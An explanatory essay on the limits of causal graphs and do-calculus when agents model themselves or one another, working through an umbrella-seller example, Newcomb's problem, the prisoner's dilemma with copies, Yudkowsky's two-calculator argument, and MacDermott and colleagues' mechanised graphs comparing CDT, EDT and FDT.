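# Limits of causal graphs when agents model themselves and one another

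## What does a causal graph assume about the agents in it?

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Each node stands for a variable, a feature of a situation that can take different values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The method goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it its modern form from the 1980s on, and epidemiologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers now use it. Its main purpose is to predict what will happen when someone intervenes to change a variable, which can't be predicted from correlations alone.

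Causal graphs often include people and firms, such as patients who take a drug or companies that set a price, and this usually works well. Problems arise when these agents model themselves or one another and act on those models. The reason is easiest to see by starting with a case where the graph works.

### A seller and a passer-by

Take a street seller of umbrellas in a town where it rains on half of all days. The seller looks at the sky and asks either a high price or a low one. A passer-by looks at the sky and at the price, and buys or walks on. Call the weather W, the asking price A and the purchase B. Weather influences both the price and the purchase, and the price influences the purchase, so the graph has three arrows: W → A, W → B and A → B. Suppose the two people behave like this:

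| Weather | Price | Chance that the seller asks it | Chance that a passer-by then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | High | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rain | Low | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Dry | High | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dry | Low | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The graph is directed, because every arrow points one way, and acyclic, because no route along the arrows leads back to where it began. Hence the usual name, directed acyclic graph or DAG. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. To find the probability of any combination of values, multiply together the probability of each variable given its parents:

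Pr(W, A, B) = Pr(W) × Pr(A | W) × Pr(B | W, A)

The chance of a rainy day, a high price and a sale together is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Statisticians call this kind of product a factorisation of the joint distribution.

Someone who only watches the stall will see that high prices go with more sales. Four in five high-price days are rainy, compared with one in five low-price days, so passers-by buy 50% of the time when the price is high (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42% of the time when it is low (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). Advising the seller to charge more on that evidence would be a mistake. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a firm that makes the same error when it advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have come anyway.

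What the seller needs is the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so overrides its usual causes. Pearl's notation for it is do(A = high). In the formula, one deletes the term for the variable on which one intervenes and puts the chosen value in everywhere else:

Pr(W, B | do(A = high)) = Pr(W) × Pr(B | W, A = high)

If the price is high whatever the weather, passers-by buy 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1). If it is low whatever the weather, they buy 60% of the time, which reverses the ranking of the two prices. On the diagram, the intervention removes the arrow W → A and keeps the other two.

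*Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (Pearl, 2013) treats setting a variable to one constant value as the basic case. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows "soft" interventions, which give a variable new probabilities and perhaps new parents, as when the seller's brother tells him to set the price by tossing a coin. The graph gives the right answer for both kinds of intervention, even though one of its two agents watches the other and responds, so the presence of choice does not by itself make the method fail.

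### The equations under the arrows

A structural causal model specifies more than the table does. It has an equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its parents and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. For the passer-by, the noise could be a number F between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, that measures his reluctance to carry an umbrella. He buys one when F is below the probability of buying that the table gives for that weather and price.

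These equations have a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. Pearl illustrates this in the *Epilogue* to his book *Causality*, the text of a 1996 lecture, with a doubler that feeds an adder, written as Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Setting Y to 0 means replacing the equation for Y with Y = 0 and solving again, which gives Z = 1. The pair X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 is algebraically equivalent, but read as mechanisms it describes a different machine, in which setting Y to 0 makes X zero and leaves Z free. Pearl calls replacing an equation in this way surgery, and the arrows are needed to show which equation to replace.

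The equations also let us answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose a passer-by bought at the low price in the rain, and we want to know whether he would have bought at the high price. Since he bought, his F must lie below 0.9. At the high price he buys only if F lies below 0.6, so the probability that he would still have bought is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. The table alone does not determine this probability, because other equations that fit it equally well give values anywhere from five-ninths to two-thirds.

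### Where the decision goes

So far the seller's price has been a variable with a probability distribution, like the weather. That suits an onlooker, but it is an odd way for the seller to think about his own price, because he is trying to choose it and doesn't need to predict it.

Influence diagrams extend causal graphs to decisions without specifying how the agent will decide. They contain chance variables such as the weather, decision variables, and utility variables for what the agent wants. Hammond and colleagues describe decision variables as having no distribution until the agent chooses one. When making a decision, the agent knows only the variables with arrows into it. The agent supplies a decision rule, which maps what he observes to what he does. All of one agent's decision rules together make up his policy.

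Suppose the high price is 10 euros, the low price is 6, and the umbrellas cost nothing. In the rain, the high price brings in an average of 6 euros per passer-by and the low price 5.40. On dry days, the high price brings in 1 euro and the low price 1.80. The best rule is therefore to ask the high price when it rains and the low price when it is dry. This earns an average of 3.90 over all days, compared with 3.50 for always asking the high price and 3.60 for always asking the low one.

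The seller's problem was easy because he could see the sky. When an agent cannot observe the causes of her own behaviour, philosophers disagree about how she should compare her options. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, so it uses Pr(outcome | do(act)). Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value when the act is treated as evidence about the outcome, so it uses Pr(outcome | act).

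The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses an invented character, Cheryl, to show how evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ. On one day in five, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency raises her probability of eating a banana on the way to work from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, raises her probability of getting a migraine by the same amount. Bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency, so it raises the probability of a migraine from about 0.12 to about 0.65. EDT therefore scores eating at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4, and recommends abstaining. CDT removes the arrow from deficiency to banana, which makes the probability of a migraine 0.26 whatever she does. It scores eating at −4.2 and abstaining at −5.2, so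 it recommends eating, and most people agree with CDT here.

Game theory studies choices made by more than one agent. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose that each passer-by buys exactly when the umbrella is worth more to him than the price. Then he cannot do better, whatever the seller's rule, and the seller cannot do better than to charge a high price in the rain and a low price when it is dry, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. To draw this game, we make the purchase a second blank and add a utility variable for the passer-by, which gives a multi-agent influence diagram.

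### What has to hold

The umbrella case works because several conditions hold in it, most of them so obviously that nobody would think to check.

The first assumption is that the graph has no cycles. Economists often ask whether this is too strict, since income affects consumption and consumption affects income. Ambuehl and colleagues give two standard answers. One is to index the variables by period, so that this month's income affects next month's consumption and so on. The other is to replace the loop with a formula that expresses its variables in terms of outside causes alone. The first works for haggling, because the offers are made in sequence. The solution is less clear when two agents each choose in advance based on what they expect the other to choose, because there is no sequence of events to spread out over time. Hammond and colleagues note that games often lead to cyclic dependencies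 of this kind.

The factorisation rests on the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect. Wet pavements and high prices go together in the seller's town, but once we know the weather, a wet pavement adds no information about the price. Pearl treats the condition as a theorem that follows if the noise terms are independent of each other. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat it more as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables. On either reading, the condition fails if a common cause is omitted or if variables overlap in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of overlap in which X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, U = X + Y and V = Y + Z. U and V are correlated, yet neither causes the other. The decisions of two agents who run through the same reasoning may overlap in this way.

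Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay as they are. The *Epilogue* illustrates it with a circuit diagram, from which an engineer can predict the effect of swapping one gate for another because the remaining gates work as before. Our passer-by also satisfies this assumption, because he responds to the sky and the price regardless of why the price is high. But suppose he cannot judge the quality of an umbrella and takes a high price as a sign of a sturdy one. The town council then imposes the high price on every stall and announces this. The price no longer indicates quality, so a sensible passer-by stops treating it as a sign of sturdiness. The intervention on the seller's mechanism has changed the buyer's mechanism, so the do-formula gives the wrong prediction even though no arrow in the original graph is wrong.

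CDT also assumes that an act can be treated as set from outside. In a randomised drug trial, a coin toss ensures this, because nothing about the patient influences the coin. But a deliberating person's choice comes from her beliefs, habits and character, which may have had other effects elsewhere in the graph. If Cheryl is sure that she is intervening, she will not think that the arrow from deficiency to banana applies to her today, and EDT will then recommend the same act as CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a deliberating agent always has a principled reason to see herself as intervening. If she does have one, much of the disagreement between the two theories disappears.

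A causal graph also assumes that every agent in it shares the same, correct view of the causal structure. People are often wrong about that structure. In another example from Ambuehl and colleagues, a voter sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, is unusual in stating the assumption explicitly. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT across a population, provided that agents have correct models of the quantities their theory tells them to compare, and that following a theory affects their welfare only through their acts. He notes that without these conditions, we can't say which theory does better.

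Finally, a causal graph assumes that each agent can tell which node in the graph is the decision it is making now. The umbrella seller knows that he is the seller, at this stall, on this morning. The closest formal concept is perfect recall, from game theory. Hammond and colleagues define it as a pattern of arrows in which every later decision of an agent has among its parents all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. Perfect recall concerns memory, so it is a less basic assumption than knowing which decision is the current one.

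### Does the deciding agent belong in the graph?

Many people who use causal graphs in their work would object that these worries about agents rest on a confusion. In their view, the graph describes the system being acted on, the decider is not part of it, and the do-operator represents her decision. Putting the decider inside the graph and asking what her act reveals about its causes, they would say, leads to absurd advice, such as avoiding the doctor to lower the probability that one is seriously ill.

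The *Epilogue* gives the example of an official who wants to know what a tax change would do. In the data, governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so taxes had causes within the system. To compare policies under the same conditions, the analyst cuts the links from these causes to the tax and treats it as set from outside. Pearl holds that causal talk is possible only because of this division between inside and outside. If the model includes the entire universe, he writes, "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

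But the decider may already belong in the graph, because other agents model her. If firms in the official's country try to foresee tax changes and move their investments beforehand, their forecasts depend on how the government decides. The analyst can cut the link between economic conditions and taxes in a calculation, but the firms still rely on that link, so a graph without the government's way of deciding omits a cause of what they do. Sjölander therefore adds variables for the decision theory that an agent follows and for the agent's subjective model of the situation. If everyone in a population followed EDT or CDT, their theory and model would together determine each person's act, and a hidden bodily state that affected neither would have no influence on it. In cases like Cheryl's, the correlation that alarms an EDT agent must therefore come, at least in part, from people who decide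 in some other way.

The practitioners seem to me right about the cases they usually face. A doctor choosing a treatment can leave herself out of the graph, and so can the umbrella seller, since the passer-by responds only to the price he sees. Their position is weaker when others respond to a forecast of what the decider will do. Each agent then leaves itself out of its own graph but includes the others, so the official's graph contains the firms and a firm's graph contains the official. Each graph may work well enough for the agent using it, but neither describes the whole situation. A graph that did would have to include every agent, leaving no one outside it to intervene.

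This difficulty is hard to avoid in three settings. In the first, two agents model each other, so each one's choice depends on what it expects of the other. In the second, one agent knows another better than that agent knows itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of a choice not yet made. In the third, an agent may be a simulation. If one agent predicts another by running a detailed copy of it, and the copy's experience matches the original's, then the agent making the decision cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, and so cannot tell which node in the graph is its own.

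## Why do causal graphs miss the link between an agent and its copy or predictor?

Adding the weather to the umbrella seller's graph fully explains why wet pavements go with high prices. A graph of an agent and its copy or predictor can likewise include a common cause from their shared past, and doing so gets the physical facts right. But adding this cause also removes the link from the agent's calculation at the moment of choice. It also does not fully explain the link for a reasoner who cannot work out every consequence of what she knows.

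### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A woman stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

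Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) writes out the expected values:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These sums use the probability of a full box given the act, Pr(full | act), so they are the ones that EDT tells her to compare, and EDT recommends one box. CDT uses Pr(full | do(act)). The contents are already settled, so this probability is the same number q for both acts:

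One box: q × $1,000,000

Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of q. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if it is better in every possible state of the world.

The value of q depends on what she expects herself to do. If she thinks the two choices equally likely, q is 0.5, and CDT's expected values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If she is almost certain that she will take both boxes, q is about 0.01, and these values fall to about $10,000 and $11,000. In this second case, the expected value of two-boxing is the same under EDT and CDT, but the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

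### Drawing the prediction

In the graph, D is the decision, P is the prediction and U is the payoff. The arrows D → U and P → U are uncontroversial, because the payoff depends on which boxes she takes and on what the predictor left in them. It is harder to decide how to connect D and P.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) start with an arrow from the decision D to the prediction P. This graph gives a passive observer the right probabilities, but the arrow is not causal, because the prediction came first. Reversing the arrow does not help, because changing the prediction would not change the decision. They therefore add a common cause C, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, with arrows to both D and P. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) uses the agent's state of mind at seven in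 the morning as the common cause. The predictor inspects that state, and it leads to the agent's choice at eight. If the agent is a computer program, the common cause can be its source code.

Suppose that half of all players take one box, and that their predisposition settles which half they belong to. All three graphs then fit the records of past games equally well. They differ about what happens when somebody intervenes:

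| Link between D and P | Chance of a full box after do(D = one box) | After do(D = two boxes) | Chance of one-boxing after do(P = one box) | After do(P = two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → P | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P → D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| D ← C → P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last row is entirely correct. Guiding the player's hand after the predictor has left cannot fill the box, and secretly tampering with the forecast cannot change her choice.

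The common-cause graph factorises as

Pr(C, D, P, U) = Pr(C) × Pr(D | C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(U | D, P)

Seeing someone take one box is evidence about her predisposition, and so about the prediction. The operation do(D = one box) deletes the term Pr(D | C), which linked her act to her predisposition. The probability of each prediction is then Pr(P | C) averaged over the predispositions in the population, whichever act she considers. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains this in terms of source code. CDT cuts the link between the act and the code that the predictor examined, so the opaque box keeps its base-rate chance of holding the million.

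An experiment could confirm these probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning acts to similar agents in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. The box would then be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so two-boxers would leave with $1,000 more on average. The calculation with do() is therefore correct about people whose choices are assigned at random. The dispute is over whether it is also a good guide for someone making up her own mind.

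### A fellow prisoner as the predictor

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version of the dilemma, two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or decline it. If one declines, the other receives $1,000,000.

| | Partner takes the $1,000 | Partner declines |
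|---|---|---|
| **I take the $1,000** | I get $1,000 | I get $1,001,000 |
| **I decline** | I get $0 | I get $1,000,000 |

Whatever the partner does, taking the thousand leaves me $1,000 better off. Yet both of us do far better if both decline.

Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into this game in a few steps. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, provided that the million depends on some process whose outcome would justify one. The best such process is to simulate the agent by building a replica, putting it in a replica of the agent's situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus. Another person in the same position, such as the agent's partner in the game, is a rougher replica but easier to find. The partner's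 choice then takes the place of the prediction.

The likeness between the partners can be very slight. Let *a* be the chance that my partner chooses as I do if I take the thousand, and *b* the chance that he does so if I decline. Conditioning on each act gives

Taking: $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000

Declining: *b* × $1,000,000

Declining has the higher expected payoff when *a* + *b* is more than 1.001, that is, when the two chances average more than 0.5005. EDT and CDT therefore disagree even when the partner predicts only slightly better than a coin flip.

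At the other extreme, the partner is an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two deterministic agents that each know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. CDT holds p fixed and scores cooperation at 2p and defection at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so it recommends defection whatever p is. EDT compares 2 for cooperation with 1 for defection and recommends cooperation. If the copy's choice matches the agent's only 90% of the time, EDT compares 1.8 with 1.2 and still recommends cooperation. The graph again has a common cause, the shared source code, and applying do() to one agent's act again cuts the path connecting it to the other's act.

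### Why causal decision theorists cut the path

The case of Cheryl's bananas has the same kind of graph, with the potassium deficiency as the common cause, and most people agree with CDT there. Defenders of CDT, often called causalists, see no difference that would justify treating the opaque box differently. Their argument is easier to see in Yudkowsky's version, where the box has no back and a friend can see inside it. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

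The obvious objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is 99% accurate, nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts a similar result for a version of the game in which both boxes are transparent, but still calls two-boxing rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. On the causalist view, one-boxers did well because they were offered a full box, which most two-boxers never were. Yudkowsky reports that causalists compare this to a superintelligence arbitrarily rewarding anyone who believes that the sky is green, which would not make the belief reasonable.

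Yudkowsky finds a difference between the two kinds of case. If the player could commit to taking only one box before the predictor examined her, then under CDT she should do so, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. Cheryl has no such reason to swear off bananas in advance, since her commitment would not affect her potassium. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause includes the way the agent decides. This difference does not refute the causalist, who can point out that the early commitment affects the contents of the box and the later choice does not.

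### Two calculators

Both sides can accept the graph with the common cause and disagree only about whether to cut it. A further argument from Yudkowsky suggests that the graph is incomplete even before anyone cuts it.

He begins with an example in which someone rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in envelopes and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. A helper at each place then rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two totals are correlated. A total of 10 in Mongolia means that the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph that leaves out the number in the envelopes misses this correlation. Adding that number as a common cause accounts for the correlation and restores the Markov condition, because anyone who knows the number learns nothing about one total from the other.

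Two calculators now replace the dice. Each is set to work out 678 × 987 and to show the result at a time when no signal could pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows they will work. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each a probability of one half.

The observer knows every physical cause of each display, so the Markov condition requires her to treat the displays as independent, with a probability of 0.25 that both show 669,186 and 0.5 that they disagree. No sensible person would believe this, and the observer would not bet as if it were true. She would gladly pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for one that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But she would not pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen,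 although it would be worth $25 if the displays were independent. She would also pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one happens, since one must. If the displays were independent, that ticket would be worth less than $1.60.

Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky answers with a forced choice between two gambles. In the first, the chooser is shot if the answer is 669,186, and in the second, he is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the sum picks the first, which implies that he puts the probability that the answer is 669,186 below 15/16. More choices like this would narrow that probability to about one half. A person needs this number in order to act, whatever we call it.

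Let c be the state that both calculators are in, and let f be the rule that turns this state into a display, so that both displays show f(c). Pearl's theorem proves the Markov condition for structural causal models by assuming that anyone using the model can work out f(c), which leaves only the uncertainty from independent noise terms. The condition fails here because that assumption doesn't hold. An ideal reasoner, who knows all the consequences of her beliefs, does meet it. Once she knows c, she is certain that each display will show 669,186. The probability that both do is 1 × 1 = 1, so the product rule holds for her.

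The bounded observer knows f and c but has not worked out f(c). No noise term or physical variable represents this uncertainty, and the same unknown value appears in both equations. She therefore assigns probability 0.5 to both displays showing 669,186, where the product rule requires 0.25. More physical detail cannot help her, because she already has all of it. The link does not require a shared origin, since she could learn what both screens will show from a pocket calculator made in another factory. Yudkowsky proposes adding a node for the answer itself, with an arrow to every machine that computes it, but he warns against reading these arrows as physical causes.

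The original graph is still right about interventions. It correctly predicts that if a cosmic ray alters the display in Mongolia, the display on Neptune doesn't change. But a bounded reasoner who relies on the graph will be wrong about what she can infer from one machine's output about the other's.

### From calculators to choices

Yudkowsky next puts an agent in the calculators' place. Andy's mind runs on a computer that allows exact copying. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy him and run the copy through the whole of Newcomb's problem, including a recording which announces that the box is already full or empty. They fill the real box if the copy takes one box. At eight, Andy hears the same recording and chooses. (He cannot tell from the inside whether he is Andy or the copy, which raises a separate problem.)

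An outside observer could know Andy's complete state at seven without being able to work out what he will do. She would still expect his choice to match the copy's. So D and P remain dependent for her even after she conditions on their common cause C, although the graph D ← C → P implies that they should be independent.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier tried to reconcile EDT with CDT by arguing that an agent who knows her own motives already has the evidence that her act would give her. If Cheryl could feel her deficiency, she would learn nothing new about it from eating a banana. Eells later extended the argument to tentative decisions and concluded that an EDT agent would take both boxes. But even if Andy read all of his own source code, his choice would still give him new evidence about the copy's choice until he had worked out what the code leads him to choose.

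Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT's graph misdescribes identical agents. To get 2p and 2p + 1, CDT varies one agent's act while holding the other's fixed, so it includes cases in which one cooperates and the other defects, which two faithful copies of a deterministic program cannot do. They write that such causal reasoning "neglects non-causal logical constraints". The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts, and that EDT requires probabilistic independence while CDT requires only causal independence. With exact copies, even logical independence is doubtful, because "I defect" and "my copy cooperates" cannot both be true.

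A causalist can reply that when we consider an intervention, we always suppose that something overrides a normal mechanism. If someone reprograms one twin after the copying, the twins can act differently. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, and agree that a programmer with that opportunity should make the agent defect. But they object that an agent who is only deciding has no such opportunity, because whatever her program leads her to do, it leads the copy to do as well.

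Lewis would not have been persuaded, because he never relied on doubts about the correlation. He held that it is rational to take the thousand no matter how alike the partners are, or how certain they are that they will decide alike. Whether each receives the million does not depend on what he does himself, so on this view the correlation gives him no control over it. Leslie (1991) answers by imagining that I have an exact double in another half of the universe. If I throw a stone, my double throws one too, so I can kill a bird over there by throwing suitably here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and concedes that it is not true causation, but thinks it just as good for getting things done. A causalist could respond that the double's throw equally guarantees mine, yet I don't think of him as moving my arm.

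Causalists and their critics disagree about what to hold fixed when an agent considers an act she may not choose. Causalists hold fixed everything the act does not physically influence, including the copy's choice, while their critics hold fixed the rule that the same program gives the same output. The calculator example cannot settle this, because it is about what a bounded reasoner should believe. Yudkowsky says that accepting his enlarged diagram does not commit anyone to his theory of choice, so a causalist could adopt the diagram and still take both boxes.

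Doing so has a drawback, which Soares and Fallenstein show by letting an agent rewrite itself. Suppose a CDT agent knows it is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. CDT recommends that it reprogram itself to cooperate, since both versions will inherit the change and it will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, CDT recommends against making the same change after the copying, because the change would then affect only one of the two. The recommendations are consistent, since the causal facts changed in between. But they mean that a CDT agent would pay, before the copying, to avoid making the choice that CDT will recommend afterwards.

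## Does it help to add a variable for how the agent decides?

In the common-cause graph for Newcomb's problem, D ← C → P, a vaguely described predisposition C causes both the player's act D and the prediction P. Several authors have replaced C with a variable for how the player decides. An analyst can then ask separately what would follow from a different act and what would follow from a different way of deciding. The two questions often have different answers, and it is hard to say which one the player should ask.

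### The decision rule becomes a variable

MacDermott and colleagues give every ordinary variable one extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the probability of each value of the variable, given the values of its other parents. In the umbrella seller's town, the mechanism of the weather is whatever makes half of all days rainy, and the mechanism of the price is the seller's pricing rule. A graph that includes mechanisms is called a mechanised graph. A tilde marks a mechanism, so the mechanism of the decision D, which is the agent's decision rule, is written D̃.

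In Newcomb's problem the player sees nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so her rule is simply "take one box" or "take both". The predictor's mechanism P̃ fixes how likely it is to make each forecast, and this depends on her rule. The graph therefore has the arrows D̃ → D, D̃ → P̃ and P̃ → P, along with D → U and P → U for the payoff. It factorises as

Pr(D̃, P̃, D, P, U) = Pr(D̃) × Pr(P̃ | D̃) × Pr(D | D̃) × Pr(P | P̃) × Pr(U | D, P)

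An analyst can now intervene on either the act or the rule. Setting the act, with do(D = one box), deletes the term Pr(D | D̃) and, as in the common-cause graph, doesn't affect the forecast. Setting the rule, with do(D̃ = one box), deletes only Pr(D̃). The player then takes one box, the predictor responds to her new rule, and the box is full 99% of the time. The expected payoff is $990,000 for the one-box rule and $11,000 for the two-box rule. EDT gave the same values to the corresponding acts, but here they are the effects of an intervention.

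For this problem, the new graph adds little to the old one beyond a better label for the common cause. It is more useful when the agent observes something before she acts, because her rule also specifies what she would do after observations she never makes.

### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by how the agent works out what follows from an option and by what it compares. The agent may condition on the option, intervene in an ordinary causal graph, or intervene in a "logical" graph, where changing what one agent's program does also changes what every copy does. In updateful theories the agent compares acts, given what it has observed, while in updateless theories it compares decision rules and does not condition on any observation. In functional decision theory (FDT), which is updateless and uses the logical graph, an agent chooses as if setting the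 output of a function that its copies and predictors also compute.

In the table, o is what the agent has observed, d is an act and r is a decision rule.

| Theory | Expected utility to maximise | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ D = d, o] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(D = d), o], causal graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
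| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(D = d), o], logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ D̃ = r] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃ = r)], causal graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃ = r)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only CDT takes both boxes in the original problem, because it cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. Updateful FDT also intervenes on the act, but its graph reverses that arrow, so choosing one box makes the player a one-boxer, and the forecast follows from that.

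Updateless CDT still defects against a copy of itself. In the ordinary causal graph, the shared source code causes both agents' rules, and neither rule causes the other. Setting one agent's rule therefore doesn't change the copy's rule, just as setting one agent's act didn't change the copy's act. So adding a variable for the decision rule helps when a predictor responds to the agent's rule, but not when a copy's rule merely has the same origin. FDT cooperates because its graph includes logical effects, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to establish such effects by experiment. They think updateless EDT, which needs only records of how agents with each rule have fared, is probably an adequate substitute.

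### Two transparent boxes

In Transparent Newcomb, the player can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expected her to take only that box on seeing it full. If she sees the $1,000,000, CDT compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only the second. EDT makes the same comparison, because she already knows what the box holds and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes.

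People who reason in this way seldom see a full box, however. Their decision rule is to take both boxes whatever they see, and the predictor usually recognises this. On average they receive

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A player whose rule is to take one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, receives

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If a CDT or EDT agent could bind herself in advance to take one box on seeing the million, she would do so. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can win just as much without binding herself if she simply acts as she would have bound herself to act. To do this, she must compare rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compares rules but considers only the cases in which the million is there, the rule of taking both boxes still comes out ahead, with $1,001,000.

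An updateless player who sees the million therefore leaves behind $1,000 she could also have had. Her rule does best on average over everything she might have seen, but not in the case she actually faces. A causalist will say that she should now act on what she knows.

### Predicting an act or predicting a rule

In a simpler version of the game, without the words "on seeing it full", the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that she will take one box. Her act depends on the contents, because she sees them before choosing, and the contents depend on a forecast of her act. For the forecast to be accurate, the graph needs a link from D to P as well as the arrow from P to D, which creates a cycle.

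The table lists the four possible decision rules. Its middle column gives the forecasts of her act that would come true in the simpler version. The last column gives her average winnings in the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, where the predictor forecasts her response to a full box and is right 99% of the time.

| Decision rule | Forecasts of her act that come true | Average winnings when the forecast is of her response to a full box |
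|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | One-boxing | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | Either | $990,010 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | Neither | $10,010 |
| Both whatever she sees | Two-boxing | $11,000 |

Any predictor of acts will always be wrong about an agent who follows the third rule. If it forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and she sees the million and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes only the empty box. The predictor therefore cannot be highly accurate about her. Under the second rule, either forecast would come true, so her rule and the predictor's accuracy don't determine what is in the box.

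The problem remains even if we don't read the arrows as causes. Someone might claim only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where a player takes one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. A player with the third rule falsifies this statistical claim too. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher Christopher Meacham deals with the problem by stipulating that players may not follow such rules. But a player could easily follow this one.

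MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the decision rule. The agent's rule includes how she would respond to a full box, and she has the rule before the predictor fills anything. The arrows run from the rule to both the forecast and the act, and from the forecast to the act, so there is no cycle. Any probabilities for the forecast given the rule are compatible with any probabilities for the act given the forecast. They propose, as a general principle for setting up decision problems, that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision.

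This changes what counts as a correct prediction, though. The predictor correctly foresees that the contrary player would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves that box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. An onlooker who compares forecasts with acts would count this as a failed prediction of two-boxing, but in the restated problem it counts as a success, because the forecast was about a situation that never arose. In the original Newcomb's problem, anyone could check the predictor's accuracy against the records, but here, whenever the second box is empty, checking the forecast would require inspecting the player's rule or rerunning the game with that box full.

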